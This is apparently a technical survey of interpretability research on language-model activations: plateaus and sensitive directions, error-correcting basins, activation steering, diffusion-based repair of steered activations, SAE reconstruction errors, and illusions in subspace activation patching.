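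Janiak and colleagues describe the residual stream as divided into stable regions with sensitive boundaries, and suggest that each region corresponds to a meaning. In the smallest Qwen2 model, the output changed almost evenly as activations moved from those for "a cloud of mist" to those for "a cloud of dust", but jumped between those for two prompts that ended in "very" and "in". The evidence that regions correspond to meanings is weak, because it comes from three similar and three dissimilar pairs of prompts, and the difference between the two kinds of pair was smaller in larger Qwen2 models.

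They also report similar regions in several other model families, but not in Gemma. Later work found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, so the earlier Gemma result may depend on the model version or the method.

### Which directions end a plateau soonest

Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that a plateau ends sooner in the direction of another natural activation than in a random direction. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this comparison. The direction from $a$ to another activation $b$ is $b-a$, so each step along it also removes some of $a$. When they used the difference between two unrelated activations instead, it made little difference whether those activations were natural or random vectors with the same covariance. Heimersheim has since added a note to the original post saying he is less confident in the result.

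The flaw affects straight paths but not rotations, because a rotation uses only the component of the direction that is perpendicular to $a$. Heimersheim and Mendel saw the same ordering when they rotated activations, but showed it for only a few prompts. The question is therefore less settled than it seems from the correction.

A difference between activations, natural or random, had a much larger effect than noise spread evenly over all directions. Most of that noise lies along directions in which activations hardly vary, so the model seems to respond less to those directions. Kang and colleagues likewise found that hidden-layer Jacobians align with the main directions of variation. If the direction claim held for activations, as it does for the pixels of many image classifiers, one would expect the opposite. However, a direction with little variance is not necessarily normal to the manifold.

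### Activations built from features

Giglemiani and colleagues tried to construct activations that the model would process like natural ones. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each vector, called a feature or latent, corresponds to one concept. If an activation were a collection of unrelated features, replacing each feature with another that is active about equally often would produce an equally natural activation.

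Activations made this way had the weakest plateaus of the four kinds of starting point that Giglemiani and colleagues compared, weaker even than those of random vectors with the right covariance. Choosing features that also had realistic angles to the strongest feature brought the plateaus up to about the level of the random vectors, still well short of natural activations. The remaining difference may be due to which features occur together, which their method didn't control.

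### Feature-specific error correction

Plateaus might exist because the model has to correct its own errors. According to the theory of superposition, a model represents features as directions in activation space and has more features than dimensions. The directions cannot all be perpendicular, so every active feature slightly activates many others. To compute reliably, the model has to suppress these small activations of many features, called interference, while still responding to a larger activation of one.

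Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, derive a test from this theory. If the model corrects errors in this way, a perturbation along a single feature should end the plateau sooner than an equally long mixture of two features. They rotate an activation towards $\cos\varphi\,d_1+\sin\varphi\,d_2$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are perpendicular, and record the angle $\alpha$ at which the change in a late layer passes a threshold. With $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ for the angles along $d_1$ and $d_2$ alone, they fit the exponent $p$ in

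$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p+\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p=1 .$$

If the model is equally sensitive to both directions, an even mixture must be $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as long as a perturbation along either one to have the same effect. At $p=2$ this factor is 1, so the model is as sensitive to the mixture as to either direction alone. As $p$ grows, the factor approaches 1.41, the value for a model that reacts only when the amount of one feature passes a threshold.

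The input Jacobian $J$ of the later layers cannot produce such a threshold. For a small perturbation $v$, the response is $\|Jv\|$, whose square is quadratic in $v$. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ have perpendicular effects downstream, this gives exactly $p=2$. A larger exponent therefore reflects behavior that a linear approximation does not capture.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared three kinds of direction that might be features with three that should not be. Contrastive directions are average differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". MELBO directions come from a search for the perturbations with the largest downstream effect. The strictest control averages the differences between randomly paired prompts, which gives directions with the same covariance as contrastive ones but no shared concept. The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B, with perturbations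 in layer 2.

| Directions | Mean $p$ | 95% interval | Median $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| SAE features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

For contrastive directions, the mean $p$ stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 in five other models and under many changes to the method. Rotating these directions towards random ones lowered $p$ steadily to 2.

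The effect is consistent but small. At $p=2.3$, an even mixture has to be only about 5% longer than a pure direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true effect is larger, because their directions only approximate the model's features. In a small artificial network with known features, $p$ was 3 to 3.4, but it fell to 2.3 to 2.6 when the test directions had a cosine of about 0.8 with the true features.

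The exponent can also be above 2, even in a linear model, if the effects of $d_1$ and $d_2$ partly cancel downstream, because their mixture then has to be longer. If the effects reinforce each other, the mixture can be shorter. Unless cancellation is more common than reinforcement among the contrastive pairs, this should raise $p$ for some pairs and lower it for others, so the medians are better evidence than the means. The medians for all three kinds of candidate feature are above 2.

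The results are evidence that language models are especially sensitive to some meaningful directions, but they don't show that a direction with a high exponent $p$ is a feature. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for the directions with the highest $p$ and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

### Circular paths through natural activations

The most detailed study of how layers treat natural and artificial activations is *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026). It rotates an activation $x$ all the way around a circle,

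$$\gamma(\theta)=\|x\|\,(\hat x\cos\theta+u\sin\theta),$$

where $\hat x$ is the direction of $x$ and $u$ is a perpendicular unit vector. One or more layers $f$ turn the circle into a closed curve $\eta(\theta)=f(\gamma(\theta))$. The speed along this curve is

$$\|\eta'(\theta)\|=\|J_f\,\gamma'(\theta)\|,$$

where $J_f$ is the Jacobian of those layers. Since $\gamma'(\theta)$ always has length $\|x\|$, the speed is the sensitivity in the direction of the path, multiplied by a constant.

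Finlayson and colleagues compared natural activations with three artificial kinds. Norm-matched activations have random directions and realistic lengths. Shuffled activations take each coordinate from a different natural activation, which keeps each coordinate's values realistic but removes the correlations between coordinates. Gaussian activations have the same mean and covariance as natural ones. In many experiments, they removed all the preceding text except the start-of-sequence marker to isolate the feedforward part of each layer, which processes each position separately.

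The first measurement was norm growth, the length of an activation after a layer divided by its length before. Natural activations grew moderately. They lay in a region of similarly modest growth, often on a small peak, and a region of high growth surrounded it. Gaussian and shuffled activations also lay in such a region, but usually not on a peak, and at many layers they shrank. To shrink an activation, a layer has to add a vector that points partly against it, which rarely happens by chance in thousands of dimensions.

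Finlayson and colleagues could not distinguish natural activations from artificial ones by the speed at a single activation. They found a difference when they followed a circle through two activations and measured the speed after several layers. Two natural activations lay in separate slow regions with a barrier of high speed between them, while two Gaussian or two shuffled activations shared one slow region.

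The table shows how well each measure distinguished natural from Gaussian activations. The first two columns use norm growth at the best and worst reported layers, and the last uses the height of the barrier between a pair.

| Model | Norm growth, best layer | Norm growth, worst layer | Barrier height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | AUROC 0.983 | 0.555 | 0.963 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.997 | 0.618 | 0.984 |
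| Qwen 3 8B | 0.965 | 0.478 | 0.938 |

The best-layer figures are somewhat inflated because the layer was chosen for its result. Results at the worst layers are close to chance. The barrier also requires two activations of the same kind, so it cannot be used to determine whether a single activation is natural.

A Gaussian activation resembles a blend of many texts. Subtracting the mean from many natural activations, summing them, dividing by the square root of their number and adding the mean back produces nearly the same distribution. Two such blends may share a slow region because no single text dominates either of them, whereas each natural activation comes from one text.

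### Comparison with image networks

The profile between two natural activations has the same shape as sensitivity along the MNIST ellipses, low at real data points and high between them. It is better evidence than the MNIST result, partly because the measurement involves no softmax, so saturation cannot explain the dips. The barrier also appears between individual pairs of activations, whereas the flat profile on the random ellipses was only an average over many runs.

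The slope budget still explains part of the barrier, since the later layers have to distinguish the two texts. It would not explain why those layers respond weakly near each text, or why Gaussian pairs have no barrier.

The results support the location claim for activations but give little support to the idea that high sensitivity marks an unfamiliar input. The output can change as slowly around an artificial activation as around a natural one. Norm growth identified artificial activations at the best layers, but it measures where the layers send an activation, not how sharply their output changes around it.

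### Error correction or simpler causes

The changing length of the activation explains part of the profile on a straight path. Transformers normalize an activation before each attention or feedforward step, so these steps respond mainly to its direction. Halfway between two perpendicular activations of equal length, a point on the straight line is 71% as long as either, and its direction changes twice as fast as at the ends. Normalization alone would make the model look more sensitive in the middle of the path. But the untrained models of Janiak and colleagues also had normalization, and their output changed almost evenly. Circular paths avoid the problem at the layer where the path begins by keeping the length constant.

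Activation lengths can still change in later layers. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, found that activations in GPT-2 Large become shorter around the boundary between two plateaus, which makes normalization more sensitive there. They repeated the experiment with a version without layer normalization and got almost identical curves, so normalization is probably not the cause. However, the modified model started from a normal GPT-2, so its other layers may have learned to reproduce the effect.

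Fixing the output of the attention blocks at its average along the path had little effect on the plateaus, while doing the same to the feedforward blocks removed them completely. The Jacobian of the feedforward blocks also peaked at the boundary, and more of their units switched on or off there, as in the image networks.

The effect builds up over layers, so each layer needs to contribute only a little. Suppose each layer moves a point that is a fraction $t$ of the way between two activations to the fraction $3t^2-2t^3$, the function from the first toy example. A perturbation of 10% shrinks to 2.8% after one layer and 0.2% after two. The slope at the midpoint is 1.5 after one layer and 7.6 after five. Shinkle and Heimersheim found the same pattern in GPT-2 Large, where plateaus became flatter and boundaries sharper with more layers between the perturbation and the measurement.

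Growing activations could also reduce the relative effect of a perturbation, but they cannot explain a response that stays flat and then rises suddenly as the perturbation gets larger. If later layers add the same large vector whether or not the activation has been perturbed, the difference becomes a smaller part of the total. This would reduce the relative response by the same factor for small and large perturbations.

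These results make it fairly clear that trained feedforward layers produce the plateaus, but less clear that they do so to correct errors. A network that sorts activations into categories would also be flat within a category and steep between categories, without needing to suppress interference. Finlayson and colleagues found that the norm growth of artificial activations gradually approaches that of natural ones over several layers, which they interpret as the model moving those activations towards natural regions. That fits error correction, but an activation can grow at a natural rate without encoding anything sensible. The exponents above 2 are more specific evidence of error correction, but they exceed 2 only slightly. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also consider that the model may return activations to a curved manifold without treating individual feature directions specially.

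### Steering between languages

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. Natural activations may lie in separate slow regions, which Finlayson and colleagues call basins. If so, a steering vector that is too short leaves the activation in its original basin, and one that is too long overshoots the target.

They tested this by making Llama 3.1 8B switch from English to Chinese. The steering vector is the difference between the average layer-16 activations of Chinese and English Wikipedia articles. They found two basins along this direction, one where the model's next token was English and another where it was Chinese. Their adaptive method moves each activation to the slowest point of the neighbouring basin, so the step length varies from token to token.

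The table gives the share of next tokens in Chinese and in other languages. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language. The tuned strength is the single length that worked best on a separate set of Wikipedia activations. The oracle uses the best length for each token, found by checking the result.

| Steering strength | Wikipedia, Chinese | Wikipedia, other | Web text, Chinese | Web text, other |
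|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Tuned | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Oracle | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from tuning. Adaptive steering adds one percentage point on Wikipedia and about three on web text, where the strength had been tuned on a different kind of document. Finlayson and colleagues take this as evidence that the basins play an active role in the model's computation. The experiment shows that the speed profile contains useful information about how far to steer, but they did not compare adaptive steering with other rules that adapt to each token, such as moving every activation to the same position along the steering direction. The measure also counts only the script of the next token, so it doesn't show whether the model would go on to write good Chinese.

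### Returning steered activations to the natural region

Strong steering often makes a model repetitive or incoherent. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, try to repair the activation after steering it. They trained a diffusion model on one billion activations from Llama models, so that it learned to turn noise into realistic activations. After steering, they rescale the activation to mean zero and variance one, giving $z$, and mix it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$,

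$$z_t=(1-t)\,z+t\,\epsilon,\qquad t=0.5 .$$

The diffusion model then removes the noise in 20 steps. This should remove anything not found in natural activations while keeping the intended change, because denoisers shrink movement perpendicular to the data more than movement along it. A larger $t$ lets the diffusion model correct the activation more but also erases more of the steering.

Luo and colleagues tested this with SAE features and with vectors for personality traits. They had another language model rate how strongly the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. At the same fluency, text from repaired activations expressed the concept more strongly than text from ordinary steering. With a vector for an "evil" persona, for example, the fluency score was 34 out of 100 at a steering strength of 3 with the repair and at a strength of 2 without it. That score is poor, and the repaired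 text in their examples is far from fluent. The repair helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as a typical activation.

They also used the Fréchet distance to check whether the diffusion model's own samples looked natural. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance was 5.93, compared with 6.91 for SAE reconstructions and 2.60 between two sets of real activations. This distance depends only on means and covariances, so Gaussian activations that matched those of real activations would score about as well as real ones. Yet Finlayson and colleagues could tell such Gaussian activations from natural ones almost perfectly. The barrier test would be a more demanding check of the samples.

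A simpler alternative is to steer towards a place where natural activations occur. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) describe the activations of two models as a collection of up to 32,000 Gaussian regions, each with a centre and ten main directions of variation. To steer, they replace $x$ with $(1-\alpha)x+\alpha\mu$, where $\mu$ is the centre of a region. This can't overshoot the centre, because $\alpha$ is at most 1. The method worked better than steering with SAE features in most of their tests. Points along the way may still be unnatural, since the path crosses the space between regions.

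### Sparse-autoencoder reconstructions

Interpretability researchers often replace an activation with its sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstruction to find out how much of the relevant information the SAE's features capture. In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that this substitution changed GPT-2's next-token probabilities far more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. He called the errors pathological because they seemed to fall in the directions that most affected the model's output.

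Lee and Heimersheim reply that the random direction was a poor comparison. Noise spread evenly over all directions has an unusually small effect, so almost any more realistic change would look pathological by comparison. When they used differences between unrelated activations instead, the effect was generally close to that of the reconstruction error, though the results varied considerably between layers.

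The reply resolves the puzzle, but reconstruction errors are still a practical problem because they can have a large effect, about the same as that of an equally long movement between natural activations. In Luo and colleagues' test on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions raised the model's loss by 0.198, while adding noise to the activations and removing it with the diffusion model raised the loss by only 0.051. They suggest that SAE reconstructions are further from the manifold. The comparison can't establish this, because an SAE has to describe the activation with a few features, while the noisy activation may retain much more of the original information.

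### Patching a subspace

Activation patching means copying an activation, or part of it, from a model's run on one text into its run on another. Aleksandar Makelov and co-authors showed in 2023 that copying the part along a certain direction can change the answer as expected even if that direction doesn't carry the relevant information, because the patch can produce an activation that neither text would.

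For example, an activation might have two coordinates. The first is 1 if the text is about a man and −1 if it is about a woman, but later layers ignore it. The second strongly affects the output but is 0 in every natural text. If we patch the component along the diagonal $(1,1)$ from a text about a woman, $(-1,0)$, into a text about a man, $(1,0)$, we get $(0,-1)$. The output changes because the second coordinate is now −1, a value it never has in natural text. The diagonal therefore appears to carry information about gender, even though the model never uses it that way.

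Zhengxuan Wu and co-authors replied in 2024 that the definition of this illusion is too broad and would also rule out explanations most people would accept. They attributed the illusions that Makelov and co-authors found in practice to how that team trained and evaluated its patches.

The geometry supports part of the reply. Almost any direction can be split into a part that affects later layers and a part that doesn't, so having both parts doesn't indicate an error. The problem arises when the part that affects the output hardly varies in natural text. One can check for this by measuring how much that part varies across real activations and by patching it alone. In the example, both texts have a second coordinate of 0, so patching only that coordinate changes nothing.
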